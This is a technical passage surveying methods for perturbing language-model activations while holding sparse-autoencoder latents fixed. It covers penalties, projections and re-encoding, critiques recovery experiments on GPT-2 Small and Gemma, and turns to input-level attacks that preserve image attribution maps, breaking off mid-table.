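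*Model Compression with Exact Budget Constraints via Riemannian Manifolds* (Helcig and Alistarh, 2026) describes the same trade-off in choosing how heavily to compress each part of a model under a fixed total size. If the penalty weight is too small, the result violates the size limit, and if it is too large, the constraint's gradient dominates. On test problems with a known optimum, Lagrangian methods, which are closely related to penalty methods, missed the limit by about 0.1, while a method that returned to the limit after every step missed it by less than $10^{-8}$.

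Another problem is that the penalty has no effect on an inactive latent until it switches on. Below its cutoff, the latent stays at zero under small movements, so its derivative is also zero.

The three-dimensional example shows both problems. When the search lowers the first readout's output with $\lambda = 10$ and steps of 0.02 times the gradient, the third coordinate rises by 0.06 per step until latent 3 crosses its threshold and its value jumps from zero to above 0.5. The penalty then pushes the coordinate back by about 0.15, which switches the latent off and removes its penalty, so the coordinate starts rising again. Whether latent 3 is active at the end depends on when the search stops. Latent 1 settles at 1.975 instead of 2.

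Researchers who train SAEs have to deal with the same missing gradient, since a latent that never activates never learns. Gao and colleagues train such latents to reconstruct the error left by the others. Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, add a "pre-act loss", a small penalty that grows as an inactive latent's pre-activation falls further below its threshold, and so pushes the latent up. A code-preserving search needs the mirror image, a hinge that pushes inactive latents down when they get too close:

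$$\mu \sum_{j \notin A} \max\bigl(0,\ \pi_j(x+\delta) - \theta_j + \kappa\bigr)$$

Here $\kappa$ is the width of a buffer below the threshold, and $\theta_j$ is zero under ReLU. The search subtracts this term from its objective. The term is zero while a pre-activation is below the buffer, so it doesn't restrict the pre-activation there. Inside the buffer, the term has a gradient along $w_j$ even though the latent is still off. With $\kappa = 0.1$ and $\mu = 5$, the third coordinate in the example stops after rising by about 0.2, and latent 3 never switches on. The answer still flips, since that takes a rise of only 0.133. The weight $\mu$ has to exceed the output's slope in this direction, which is 3. With $\mu = 2$, the coordinate would keep rising through the buffer.

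Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, also take gradients through pre-activations, but they look for inputs that change or imitate a code. They then score each candidate on the real sparse code. These two steps also suit a code-preserving search, but their gradient loss, the cosine similarity between two full sets of pre-activations, suits it less well. The inactive latents far outnumber the active ones and would dominate the cosine, although most of their pre-activations can fall by any amount without changing the code.

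The choice of optimiser also matters. The widely used Adam divides each coordinate's step by a running average of the size of its past gradients. *AdamO* (2026), which concerns reinforcement learning, shows that one spike in a penalty's gradient inflates this average and distorts later steps. With the usual decay rate of 0.999, a single gradient 100 times the normal size leaves steps at about 31% of their normal length 50 steps later, and at 46% after 1,000. A JumpReLU latent that suddenly switches on under a heavy penalty can cause such a spike. To avoid the distortion, *AdamO* keeps the constraint out of the loss and applies it as a separate correction to the step.

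### Projection

Projection removes the forbidden part of each gradient before the step. Cui and colleagues use it to search for perturbations that restore an answer after a clamp. For the two-name task in GPT-2 small, they select latents estimated to increase the correct name's lead. They clamp these latents to zero and keep only the prompts where this turns a correct answer into a wrong one. They then perturb the activation at the token where the model gives its answer.

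Let $x_c$ be the activation after clamping, $c$ the clamped values, $W_S$ the matrix of the chosen latents' encoder rows and $D_S$ the matrix of their decoder directions. Cui and colleagues minimise a recovery loss under four constraints. The loss here falls as the model's output shifts towards the correct name.

| Constraint | Condition | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| C1, encoder orthogonality | $W_S\,\delta_\tau = 0$ at every perturbed token $\tau$ | Enforced by projection |
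| C2, activation stability | $\lVert z_S(x_c+\delta) - c \rVert \le \epsilon_{\text{act}}$ | Measured afterwards |
| C3, decode stability | $\lVert D_S\,(z_S(x_c+\delta) - c) \rVert \le \epsilon_{\text{dec}}$ | Measured afterwards |
| C4, perturbation budget | $\lVert \delta \rVert_F \le \epsilon_\delta$ | Enforced by norm clipping |

The norm in C4 is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squares over all coordinates and all perturbed tokens. Because the search does not enforce C2 and C3, it can restore the answer while violating them. A success rate from this method therefore means little without the drift figures.

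The projector $P_S$ is the matrix $P$ defined earlier for the active latents, with $W_S$ in place of $W_A$. Starting from $\delta = 0$, each round computes the gradient of the loss with the clamp still on, multiplies it by $P_S$ at every token and takes a step against the result. If $\delta$ has become too long, norm clipping shortens it:

$$\delta \leftarrow \delta \cdot \min\!\left(1,\ \frac{\epsilon_\delta}{\|\delta\|_F}\right)$$

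Cui and colleagues also run the search without the projector. Comparing the two runs shows how much the constraint reduces recovery and how far the chosen latents move without it.

Norm clipping is safe here because it shortens a vector without changing its direction, but clipping each coordinate separately is unsafe because it can change the direction. The vector (2, −1) is orthogonal to the encoder row (1, 2), but limiting every coordinate to between −1 and 1 turns it into (1, −1), whose dot product with the row is −1. Adam causes the same problem because its first step has the same size in every coordinate, which would also turn (2, −1) into a multiple of (1, −1). Helcig and Alistarh project the gradient before passing it to Adam, so that momentum does not build up in the forbidden direction, and then correct the position after the step. With one SAE at one layer, this correction only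 requires multiplying $\delta$ itself by $P_S$.

Rounding limits how precisely a perturbation can hold the latents fixed. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, run Gemma and Llama in 16-bit bfloat16, compute their edits in 32 bits and convert the result back. Neighbouring bfloat16 numbers between 8 and 16 are 0.0625 apart, so rounding can shift a coordinate in that range by up to 0.03. Over thousands of coordinates, these shifts can slightly change a latent's pre-activation, even when the computed perturbation was exactly orthogonal to the latent's encoder direction.

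The projector keeps only the latents whose rows are in $W_S$ fixed. To keep the whole code fixed, the search has to include the rows of all active latents and check that the inactive ones stay below their cutoffs. When an inactive latent reaches its cutoff, the search can either shorten the step or add that latent's row to $W_S$ and continue in the many remaining directions.

### Latents at several layers

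Suppose we want to hold fixed the latents of SAEs at layers 5, 8 and 11, and the perturbation enters at layer 5. Making it orthogonal to the encoder rows at layer 5 keeps the latents there fixed, but later layers transform it, and by layer 8 it may have a component along that SAE's encoder rows. Attention can also carry the perturbation to later tokens.

Cui and colleagues handle this by putting the deviations of all held latents into one vector. For latent $i$ at layer $m$, with clamped value $c_{m,i}$,

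$$\Phi_S(\delta) = \bigl(z_{m,i}(\delta) - c_{m,i}\bigr)_{(m,i) \in S}$$

The Jacobian $J_t$ of this map at step $t$ has one row per held latent, which gives the rate at which the latent's value changes with each coordinate of $\delta$. The search replaces the encoder rows with these rows:

$$P_{J_t} = I - J_t^\top (J_t J_t^\top)^{+} J_t$$

It has to recompute $J_t$ at each step, because the rates change as the activation moves.

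Projection holds the latents fixed only to first order. A step $u$ changes the latents by $J_t u$, where $J_t$ is the current Jacobian, plus terms that grow with the square of the step, and the projection removes only $J_t u$. Suppose a later latent's value equals the distance of a two-dimensional activation from the origin. At the point (1, 0) the value is 1, and the projection allows only vertical movement. A single vertical step of length 1 raises the value to 1.414. Ten steps of 0.1, recomputing the Jacobian before each one, raise it to 1.049, and a hundred steps of 0.01 raise it to 1.005. Smaller steps reduce the drift but don't remove it, and in this example every step increases the value.

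Adding a correction after each step works better. Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, turned a picture of a goose into one of a Scottish terrier while an image classifier remained confident that it was a goose. They removed from each step the component along the gradient of the classifier's loss. Since curvature could still lower the confidence, they added a small push back up every time. For a set of latents, the corresponding correction is

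$$\delta \leftarrow \delta - J_t^\top (J_t J_t^\top)^{+}\, \Phi_S(\delta)$$

which moves the latents back towards their targets by the shortest route, again to first order. One can repeat it until the remaining deviation is small enough. The update that Cui and colleagues give has no such correction, so their drift figures for several layers include whatever the curvature added.

Two details that are harmless at a single layer cause problems here. First, scaling $\delta$ down to the norm budget can change the held latents, because the perturbations that preserve them form a curved surface, and shrinking $\delta$ generally moves it off that surface. Second, a latent that is off has a derivative of zero, so its row in $J_t$ is zero and the projection, like the simple penalty, does not account for it. Defining $\Phi_S$ with pre-activations instead of latent values restores the missing rows.

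The Jacobian also accounts for most of the compute. The usual method takes one backward pass through the model per held latent, so 20 held latents and 100 steps require 2,000 passes in addition to the 100 for the output. At a single layer, these extra passes are unnecessary because the encoder rows are already known and $P_S$ never changes.

### Re-encoding to a tolerance

A third approach specifies the values that the encoder must return and solves for a perturbation that produces them. Che and Li use it to copy latent values from one input to another. In one experiment they take 147 latents, spread over six layers of the small model Pythia-70M, that affect whether a verb agrees with its subject. They copy the values from a prompt such as "The nurse" into "The nurses" and look at the scores of "is" and "are". Their "encoder-constrained update" looks for a $\delta$ such that

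$$\max_{k \in S}\ \bigl|z_k(x+\delta) - a_k^\star\bigr| \le 10^{-3}$$

where $a_k^\star$ is the requested value of latent $k$. In a code-preserving search, the requested values are simply the original ones. Each round then takes a step that improves the output, encodes the result, and corrects $\delta$. At a single layer, the shortest correction for latents that are active is

$$\delta \leftarrow \delta + W_S^\top (W_S W_S^\top)^{+}\bigl(a^\star - z_S(x+\delta)\bigr)$$

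The search repeats the encoding and the correction until every held latent is within the tolerance, and rejects the perturbation if this fails.

As long as no latent crosses a cutoff, a step followed by this correction ends at the same point as a projected step. The advantage of re-encoding is that it checks the result with the actual encoder, including its thresholds and rankings, so it can detect a latent that has switched on, dropped out of the top $k$ or changed because of rounding.

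The tolerance must be tighter when the output responds more strongly to the held latents. If each of 100 held latents changes the gap between the two names by 0.5 points per unit, a tolerance of 0.001 limits the change from moving them to about 0.05 points. A tolerance of 0.1 allows a change of 5 points, enough to overturn a 3-point lead for "Mary" through the held latents alone.

The effect of a tolerance also depends on the activation function. Under JumpReLU, any tolerance below a latent's threshold keeps an inactive latent off. Under ReLU, the latent can become slightly active within the same tolerance, so the set of active latents can change even when every latent's value stays within the tolerance.

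Matching the latents closely does not guarantee natural behaviour. Che and Li compared their constrained update with the more common method of adding the requested change along the decoder directions. The decoder update missed the requested values by about 0.21 on average in the worst case, compared with less than a millionth for the constrained update. Yet the decoder update reproduced 95% of the natural difference in verb scores, compared with 80% for the constrained update. Later layers take the whole activation as input, and the two updates change different parts of it.

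### Why clamped latents re-encode to other values

The decoder update misses its target because the encoder and decoder are not inverses. Clamping the latents in $S$ from $z_k$ to $c_k$ adds $(c_k - z_k)\,d_k$ to the activation for each of them. If one then encodes the new activation $x_c$, latent $i$ has the pre-activation

$$\pi_i(x_c) = \pi_i(x) + \sum_{k \in S} (w_i \cdot d_k)(c_k - z_k)$$

The latent reaches its clamped value only if $w_i \cdot d_i$, which Che and Li call its self-gain, is 1 and the contributions from the other clamped latents cancel. For a latent in Gemma 2 2B that responds to unfamiliar names, they measured a self-gain of about 0.28, so a clamp meant to raise it by 10 raises it by only about 2.8. Che and Li compensated by applying about 3.5 times the intended change. With a target of 15.54, the median result was then 15.45.

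The terms for the other latents can switch latents off as well as on. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) added random combinations of decoder directions to an activation, scaled to the activation's length. Although the combinations moved only in the positive direction of each latent, some previously active latents no longer appeared in the code.

The measured drift of a latent depends on the baseline. Suppose an experimenter clamps a latent from 10 to zero, and its self-gain is 0.28. Re-encoding the clamped activation gives the latent a value of 7.2 before the search begins, so its drift is already 7.2 from the clamped value but zero from the re-encoded value. Cui and colleagues define measures of both kinds, and Li and colleagues define the overlap of active sets to compare codes.

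| Measure | Definition | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Activation drift | $\lVert z_S(x_c+\delta) - c \rVert$ | Clamped values |
| Decode drift | $\lVert D_S\,(z_S(x_c+\delta) - c) \rVert$ | Clamped values |
| Relative drift | $\lVert z_S(x_c+\delta) - z_S(x_c) \rVert \,/\, (\lVert z_S(x_c) \rVert + \epsilon)$ | Re-encoded values |
| Zero reactivation | Behaviour restored and every held latent at most $\eta$ | Zero |
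| Active-set overlap | Shared latents among the $k$ most active, divided by $k$ | Another code |

A projected search can show a large activation drift and fail the zero-reactivation test even if it never moved the held latents, because the clamp itself produced the difference. Clamping can also hide a change. With a self-gain of 1.2, clamping the latent from 10 to zero leaves a pre-activation of −2, so a search could raise that pre-activation by almost 2 while every measure based on latent values stayed at zero.

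Relative drift isolates the effect of the perturbation, but it has weaknesses. If the clamped latents re-encode to zero, the denominator is only the small constant $\epsilon$, and a trivial change gives an enormous ratio. If one latent is much larger than the others, the ratio can hide large changes in the small ones. For four latents with values (10, 1, 1, 1), switching off one of the small ones gives a relative drift of only 0.099. Reporting the largest change in any single latent avoids this.

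The measures restricted to $S$ don't detect changes in the other latents. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) measures such changes for ordinary steering by adding one decoder direction and counting how many latents in a fixed panel of frequently active ones change by more than 0.05 at a later layer. Duan then divides this count by the size of the change in the model's logits. The same count over all latents outside $S$ would show whether a perturbation mainly changed the reconstruction error or changed other labelled latents.

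### Choosing a method

The methods differ in how firmly they hold the chosen latents and in how much computation they need.

| Method | Held latents | Cost per step | Other latents switching on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared penalty | Some drift remains | One backward pass | No warning without a hinge |
| Projection, one layer | Exact pre-activations, up to rounding | One backward pass and a small matrix product | Possible unless the search adds their rows |
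| Jacobian projection | First order only | One further backward pass per held latent | Possible |
| Re-encoding | Within the tolerance | Repeated encoding and correction | Caught if the check covers the full code |

TopK needs the most care. If the search holds every active latent fixed, the cutoff doesn't move, and the SAE behaves like a JumpReLU SAE whose shared threshold is the smallest active pre-activation. The hinge then works unchanged. If the search holds only a selected set fixed, the cutoff can move, and other latents can overtake the selected ones despite the projection. In that case, a hinge would have to recompute the cutoff at every step, and its gradient would change abruptly whenever a different latent became the weakest active one. It therefore seems best to project during the search and re-encode the full activation at the end, since violations during the search don't matter.

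Experimenters can also combine the methods in other cases. Projection holds the active latents fixed with little computation, a hinge penalty keeps the nearest inactive ones below their cutoffs, and a final re-encoding checks the result. As a control, Che and Li include an edit with a target change of zero, which exposes coding mistakes. They set their tolerance in advance and exclude results from edits that fail to meet it.

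To make a result interpretable, researchers have to report which latents they held fixed, whether they fixed each latent's value or only whether it was active, and at which layers and tokens they perturbed the activation and checked the latents. A perturbation at one token can't change the latents at other tokens in the same layer, but it can change them in later layers, so checking a single token may miss those changes. Researchers who clamped a latent also have to give the unit of the clamp value. In *AxBench* (2025), for example, the clamping factor is a multiple of the latent's maximum activation, so a factor of 5 does not mean a latent value of 5.

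Papers should report the tolerance alongside the drift that the search actually produced and the baseline used to measure it. They should also give the norm budget relative to the size of the activations, because a perturbation of length 40 is 5% of an activation of length 800 but 40% of one of length 100. The budget can apply to each token or to all of them together, and papers should state which. A total L2 norm of 40 spread evenly over 16 tokens allows 10 per token, but a search could put all 40 on one token. If a search fails, the paper should also report the number of steps and starting points, since a search that follows local gradients can stop before it reaches a perturbation that would have worked.

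## Experiments that hold chosen latents fixed in language models

Cui and colleagues tested their projected search on several tasks. For each task, they kept only the examples where the clamp suppressed a behavior the model had shown before, such as picking the right name. They froze the language model and the SAE and ran a separate search for each example.

Because of this selection, a recovery rate of 100% means that the search succeeded on every example where clamping the latents had stopped the model from giving the right answer. The rate excludes examples where the model still answered correctly, but these are also relevant because their answers did not depend on the clamped latents.

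### Restoring a name in GPT-2 Small

In the two-name task, the clamp turned a correct answer into a wrong one on 37 prompts. The search restored the right name on all of them, both with and without the projection. The 95% Wilson interval for the underlying rate is about 91% to 100%. The projected search ended with lower activation drift and lower decode drift than the unprojected search. The fraction of clamped latents that were active again after the projected search was 0.016, and on most prompts none were.

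A search succeeds here if it raises the logit difference above zero, even if the result is far from the original value. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured a lead of 2.57 points for the correct name in the same model on the same task. Raising a prompt's logit difference from −0.1 to 0.1 would count as a full recovery, so the difficulty of recovery depends on how far below zero the clamp had pushed each prompt's difference.

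### Restoring a probe's verdict

Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) is a test from the benchmark suite *SAEBench* (2025). It uses probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations, each to recognise one class, such as one profession in a set of short biographies. TPP picks the latents most relevant to a class, sets them to zero and measures how much each probe's accuracy falls. If the latents are specific to that class, only its probe should get worse. Cui and colleagues took the latents that TPP selects at layer 5 of a Gemma model and kept the examples where zeroing them turned a positive probe result negative.

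Each cell in the table gives the figure without projection, then the figure with it. "Clean recovery" counts the cases where the search restored the probe result and every clamped latent stayed off. It is unclear what total Cui and colleagues divide this count by. With projection, clean recovery is higher than recovery for the third set of biographies, which would be impossible if both were shares of the same examples.

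| Dataset | Recovery | Activation drift | Clean recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, set 1 | 0.831 → 0.754 | 0.248 → 0.059 | 0.128 → 0.715 |
| Biographies, set 2 | 0.803 → 0.745 | 0.041 → 0.034 | 0.140 → 0.703 |
| Biographies, set 3 | 0.720 → 0.629 | 0.050 → 0.040 | 0.107 → 0.710 |
| Amazon reviews | 0.924 → 0.869 | 0.039 → 0.022 | 0.035 → 0.594 |
| Average | 0.819 → 0.749 | 0.094 → 0.039 | 0.103 → 0.680 |

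With the projection, average reactivation fell from 0.013 to 0.002, and clean recovery rose on every dataset. Average drift also fell, but most of the drop came from the first set of biographies. Across the other three datasets, average drift fell only from about 0.043 to 0.032.

The model's own output plays no part in this experiment, and that makes recovery much easier. A linear probe gives an activation $x$ the score $p \cdot x + c$. If the probe reads the layer that the search perturbs, its gradient is the same vector $p$ everywhere, and the best perturbation has a simple formula. With $P$ as the projector for the clamped latents, a score of $-s$ returns to zero after a step of length

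$$\frac{s}{\|Pp\|}$$

along $Pp$. Every example is therefore recoverable with a large enough budget, unless $p$ lies entirely in the span of the clamped latents' encoder rows. The recovery rate of 0.749 then depends mostly on the budget and the number of steps, and is a poor measure of how much information survived the clamp.

Restoring a probe's output also doesn't guarantee that the model's behaviour returns. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe for true and false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They ranked an SAE's latents by their alignment with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's True/False answer was to each. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 latents. Removing 16 latents that ranked high on both lists flipped the model's answer on 13% of statements, and removing 54 flipped it on 27%. Removing latents that ranked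 high only on the probe's list flipped 6%, and removing random latents flipped 1%. Yet the probe-only latents moved the probe's score about five times as much as the latents high on both lists. A perturbation could likewise restore a probe's output along directions that later layers barely use.

TPP has problems. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran it five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. With 50 latents set to zero, the standard deviation of the scores was 23% of their mean. With 500, the scores fell as an SAE trained, which would make an untrained SAE look better than a trained one. Chanin advises against evaluating SAEs with TPP. Cui and colleagues don't rely on the score, and they keep only examples where zeroing the latents worked, so the noise affects their experiment less. But TPP may select poor latents for a class, in which case a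 recovery would reveal little about the best set of latents in the dictionary.

### Multiple-choice answers and the norm budget

Cui and colleagues also tested a form of unlearning in which the clamp stops the model from correctly answering multiple-choice questions on one subject. This experiment does use the model's own answers. Of 91 answers the clamp had changed, the unprojected search restored all of them, and the projected search restored 90 with zero measured drift.

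They give a 95% interval of 94.0 to 99.8% for the projected search, but it is probably too narrow. They present each question with its four answers in all 24 possible orders and count every order in which the clamp changes the answer as a separate case. The 91 cases could therefore come from as few as four questions, and cases from the same question are unlikely to be independent.

On six such cases, they varied the norm budget. The projected search restored none of the answers at a budget of 2, four at 5 and all six at 10, with zero measured drift. It also restored all six at 20. The unprojected search also reached six, but its average drift rose to 2.25 at a budget of 20.

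The failures at a budget of 2 mean that a very small perturbation was not enough for these answers, at least for this search. It is harder to judge whether 10 is small, because Cui and colleagues don't give the length of the activations in this test. Six cases are too few to estimate how the required budget varies between questions.

### What the projection guarantees

The multiple-choice test showed zero drift because, at a single layer, the projection prevents any change in the clamped latents' pre-activations, apart from rounding. This confirms that the projection works as intended, but the result would have been the same however good or poor the SAE was.

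Exact projection should have prevented any reactivation, so the reactivation figures of 0.016 and 0.002 probably come from the clamp. A latent clamped to zero can re-encode to a positive value before the search takes its first step. The multiple-choice test clamps latents to negative values, which re-encoding cannot produce under ReLU or JumpReLU, so the drift of exactly zero there is presumably measured from the re-encoded values.

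The recoveries, in contrast, are findings, because the projection does not guarantee that any remaining direction restores the answer. If the output had depended on the activation only through the clamped latents, the projected gradient would have been zero and the search could not have moved. The drift of the unprojected search is also a finding, although a weaker one. Nothing forced that search to move the clamped latents, so the drift suggests that part of the output gradient lay along their encoder rows.

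Cui and colleagues also ran a safety-related case study, in which nearly all of the restored effect lay in the part of the activation that the SAE does not reconstruct. This result is informative because they held only selected latents fixed, so the effect could have come through others, such as a second latent with a similar meaning. If they had held every latent fixed, the reconstruction could not have changed, so the effect would have lain outside it by definition.

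It is also less surprising than it may sound, because with 60 active latents in a 2,304-dimensional space, a random perturbation has on average only 2.6% of its squared length in the span of their encoder rows. Unless the perturbation switches on other latents, nearly all of it goes into the error. The parts of the perturbation should therefore be compared by their effect on the output, which their length predicts poorly. Cui and colleagues report this breakdown only for the case study, and other latents may have contributed more in the two-name task.

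### Reversing the clamp without moving the latent

A projected search might also succeed by undoing much of the clamp. Take a latent with value $z$, an encoder row $w$ and a decoder direction $d$, both of length 1, and let $c$ be the cosine between them. Clamping the latent to zero subtracts $z d$ from the activation. The search can't simply add $z d$ back, because that would raise the latent again. But it can add

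$$z\,(d - c\,w)$$

which is orthogonal to $w$ and so leaves the latent's pre-activation alone. This restores a share $1 - c^2$ of the movement along $d$. At a cosine of 0.8, the average for Gemma-2-9B, the share is 36%. At 0.55, the average in that model's early layers, it is 70%.

A larger step in the same direction, about $1.67z$ long at a cosine of 0.8, restores all of it. If later layers respond mainly to movement along $d$, such a step largely cancels the clamp while the latent stays exactly at its clamped value. Decode drift doesn't detect this because it is calculated from changes in the re-encoded latent values, and the step leaves those values the same.

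Such a recovery would still be evidence that the latent's value doesn't capture everything that later layers respond to. But the cause would be a mismatch between an existing latent's encoder and decoder, so the recovery would not mean that the SAE lacks a feature or that the model has a second way of finding the right name.

One could separate these explanations by also making the perturbation orthogonal to the clamped latents' decoder directions. With 20 clamped latents, this would add only 20 equations to the existing 20. If recovery still occurred at a similar budget, the reversal explanation would be much less plausible. Cui and colleagues do not report this test, so their recovery rates may combine reversed clamps with effects unrelated to the clamped latents.

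### Comparison with the dimension count

The residual stream of GPT-2 Small has 768 dimensions. Holding 20 latents fixed would leave 748, and a random gradient would keep about 98.7% of its length after projection. With 100 held latents, it would keep about 93%. TPP can zero up to 500 latents. Holding that many in a 2,304-dimensional stream, a random gradient would still keep 88% of its length.

Based on dimensions alone, the projection should make the search only slightly harder, and the results fit this expectation. Recovery in the two-name task was 37 out of 37 with and without the projection. With the projection, recovery fell from 91 to 90 in the multiple-choice test and from 0.819 to 0.749 for the probes.

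This agreement does not mean that the output gradient is random with respect to the clamped latents. If the projection removed half of the gradient's length instead of 2%, the search would need a step about twice as long, and it would still succeed if the budget allowed that step. A recovery rate measured with a generous budget therefore can't distinguish the two cases.

The smallest budget at which each search succeeds would be more informative. For small perturbations, the unprojected search's smallest budget divided by the projected search's is approximately $\|Pg\|/\|g\|$, the share of the gradient's length that the projection keeps. If the unprojected search needed a length of 4 and the projected search 5, the ratio would be 0.8, and the clamped latents' encoder rows would account for about 36% of the gradient's squared length. Comparing this percentage with the one for equally many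 random latents would show how much of the output's sensitivity the chosen latents capture.

### Influence and bottlenecks

One successful edit is enough to show that a set of latents influences a behaviour. The set is a bottleneck only if the behaviour has to pass through it under every perturbation within the budget. A single perturbation that recovers the behaviour while the latents stay fixed therefore refutes the bottleneck claim for that example, but failed searches don't prove the claim, because a better search might succeed.

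We can't tell from the size of a clamp's effect whether there is a bottleneck. Suppose a model answers "Mary" when either of two signals is present. If both are present, removing one changes nothing, but adding that one to an activation with neither would produce the answer. If the model instead needs both signals, removing either one destroys the answer, but adding just one doesn't produce it. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) gives a general account of this asymmetry. The effect of disrupting one component in a working run also includes that component's interaction with routes that bypass it.

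GPT-2 Small has a bypass of this kind in the two-name task, and it appears without a search. Three attention heads, components that move information between tokens, help produce the correct name. When Gong and colleagues removed all three, the correct name's lead of 2.57 changed by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensated. Removing the three heads together with the backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects. When they removed the three main heads and also froze the heads their method had identified as backups, so that these couldn't compensate, the lead fell sharply.

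The three heads therefore influence the answer without being a bottleneck. The backup route is part of the model's own computation, whereas a searched perturbation comes from outside and may produce a state that no text would. This makes recovery by search weaker evidence of a second mechanism, but it refutes just as well the claim that the chosen latents completely control the output.

SAE latents can also have influence without being a bottleneck. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) reports an experiment on tasks that a model infers from examples in the prompt. On one task, zeroing five selected latents while keeping the reconstruction error lowered accuracy to 95.7%, compared with 98.3% for random sets of similarly active latents. The difference is far too large to be due to chance, but the model still solved nearly all of the prompts.

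A latent can also matter for one behaviour and hardly at all for a closely related one. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* reports that removing a single French latent from Gemma 3 suppressed its ability to write French but left its comprehension intact. A claim that some latents form a bottleneck therefore has to specify the behaviour, and recovery on one task doesn't refute the claim for another.

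### Controls and missing tests

Comparing projected and unprojected searches isolates the effect of the constraint but doesn't measure how powerful the search is. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) recommends controls for edits to SAE latents, including edits of zero size, other edits of the same magnitude, and measurements of unrelated behaviour. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) uses random edits that leave the output equally coherent to check whether a metric can distinguish a change to chosen latents from a generic disturbance.

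A useful control for the two-name task would be to run the same search, with the same budget and the same latents held, but reward a third name that doesn't occur in the prompt. If the search reached that name just as easily, it could write almost any answer into the activation, and restoring "Mary" would be poor evidence that information about Mary had survived the clamp. The evidence would be considerably stronger if the search needed a much larger budget to reach the third name.

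Another control would compare the chosen latents with other sets that do equal damage when clamped. Gong and colleagues did this for attention heads. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they kept the 16 that best matched the real set in damage to the task, total change in the output and depth. Their method for finding backup heads scored about 0.94 with the real set and 0.40 with the matched sets, where 0.5 is chance. For SAE latents, the equivalent result would be that the matched sets are easier to recover from than the chosen set, which would mean the chosen latents are at least closer to a bottleneck than an arbitrary set.

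The searches also use the model's gradients and fit a new perturbation to each example. This is reasonable for a test of completeness, since one counterexample is enough, but each of the 37 perturbations could depend on a different quirk of the later layers. A single direction that was found on half of the prompts and restored the answer on the other half would be more interesting. It would be a candidate for a feature that the dictionary lacks, and researchers could look for inputs on which it naturally varies.

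Cui and colleagues similarly conclude only that recovery is possible in the settings they tested, and note that other dictionaries or broader clamps might give different results. Their samples are small, and they tested only GPT-2 Small and Gemma models. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no independent replication.

No published experiment appears to hold the full code fixed in a language model either, although the projected search would need few changes to do so. In GPT-2 Small, fixing 60 active latents would still leave at least 708 dimensions to search. The search could start from an ordinary activation, with no clamp to reverse, and try to turn a right answer into a wrong one. With the code fixed, any change in the output would have to come through the reconstruction error.

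## Experiments that perturb the input instead of the activation

The activation-level searches restored most of the suppressed answers, but they may have done so with internal states that the model never enters by itself. Changing the text or image instead avoids this problem but makes the search harder.

### Which activations an input can produce

In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved, under assumptions they call practical, that almost surely no prompt reproduces the activation that steering creates. The intuition is that the set of possible texts is countable, so texts produce isolated points in a continuous space, and an activation shifted by an arbitrary vector almost never lands exactly on one. Mishra and colleagues therefore caution against treating successful steering as evidence about what prompts can do. The theorem covers only exact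 matches, so some prompt might still produce a nearby activation and the same answer.

Images are much less restrictive. CLIP models learn to match images with captions. A common version, ViT-B/32, reads a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers. It cuts the image into 49 patches and adds a class token, which collects information for the final classification. Each token has 768 numbers, so one layer holds 38,400. The image has about four times as many, so pixel changes could in principle move the layer's activations in every direction, although some directions may need changes far larger than any reasonable limit on their norm.

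Text can only be changed in discrete steps. The vocabulary of Llama 3 8B has more than 128,000 tokens, so a text of 20 tokens has about 2.6 million single-token replacements, each of which changes the activation by a fixed amount. If 100 latents are active, keeping their exact values would require 100 real numbers to match. A text search therefore needs to allow some tolerance in the latent values or require only that the set of active latents (the support) stays the same.

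Changing the input also changes the latents at many tokens at once. In a language model it affects the changed token and every later one, and in a vision transformer it can affect every patch. A strict test has to hold the latents fixed at every token, not only the one where the model answers, because attention in later layers can bring in changes from the other tokens. This includes the replaced token, whose latents in early layers probably depend heavily on which token it is. A compromise would be to find a replacement that preserves the latents at the answer token, then copy only that token's new activation into the original run. The copied activation would come from real text, but its combination with the other tokens' activations would not.

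### Images that keep their attribution map

Researchers were already changing a model's output while holding an explanation fixed before they applied SAEs to language models. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, worked with attribution maps, which score each pixel by its importance to an image classifier's decision. They looked for a slightly altered image $x$ that the classifier $f$ assigns to a chosen wrong class $c_t$, while the interpreter $g$, the method that draws the map, still returns a chosen map $m_t$. Usually $m_t$ was the map of the original image $x_0$. The search minimises a loss with two parts:

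$$-\log f_{c_t}(x) + \lambda\,\|g(x; f) - m_t\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x - x_0\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

The first part falls as the wrong class becomes more probable, and the second penalizes changes to the map. The constraint limits the change in each pixel value to at most $\varepsilon$. The search takes gradient steps and clips each pixel back into the allowed range, a method called projected gradient descent (PGD).

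Zhang and colleagues found it much more efficient to run a fixed number of ordinary attack steps, such as 400, before adding the map term than to use both terms from the start. For maps computed from the classifier's gradient, they also had to replace the derivative of ReLU with a smooth approximation. Such a map is itself a gradient, so changing it requires second derivatives, which are zero in a ReLU network. A search that penalises SAE latents has a similar problem, because an inactive latent has no gradient.

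Zhang and colleagues tested four interpreters on two classifiers, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-169, with 1,000 correctly classified photographs for each. Gradient saliency scores a pixel by the gradient of the class probability, and class activation mapping (CAM) uses the last convolutional layer. MASK searches for the pixels that lower the class probability most when replaced with noise, and RTS trains a second network to predict the map. The table gives the share of images that changed class on each classifier. It also gives the average per-pixel difference between the original and altered maps on ResNet-50, for an ordinary attack and for the two-part loss.

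| Interpreter | Class changed, ResNet / DenseNet | Map difference, ordinary attack | Map difference, two-part loss |
|---|---|---|---|
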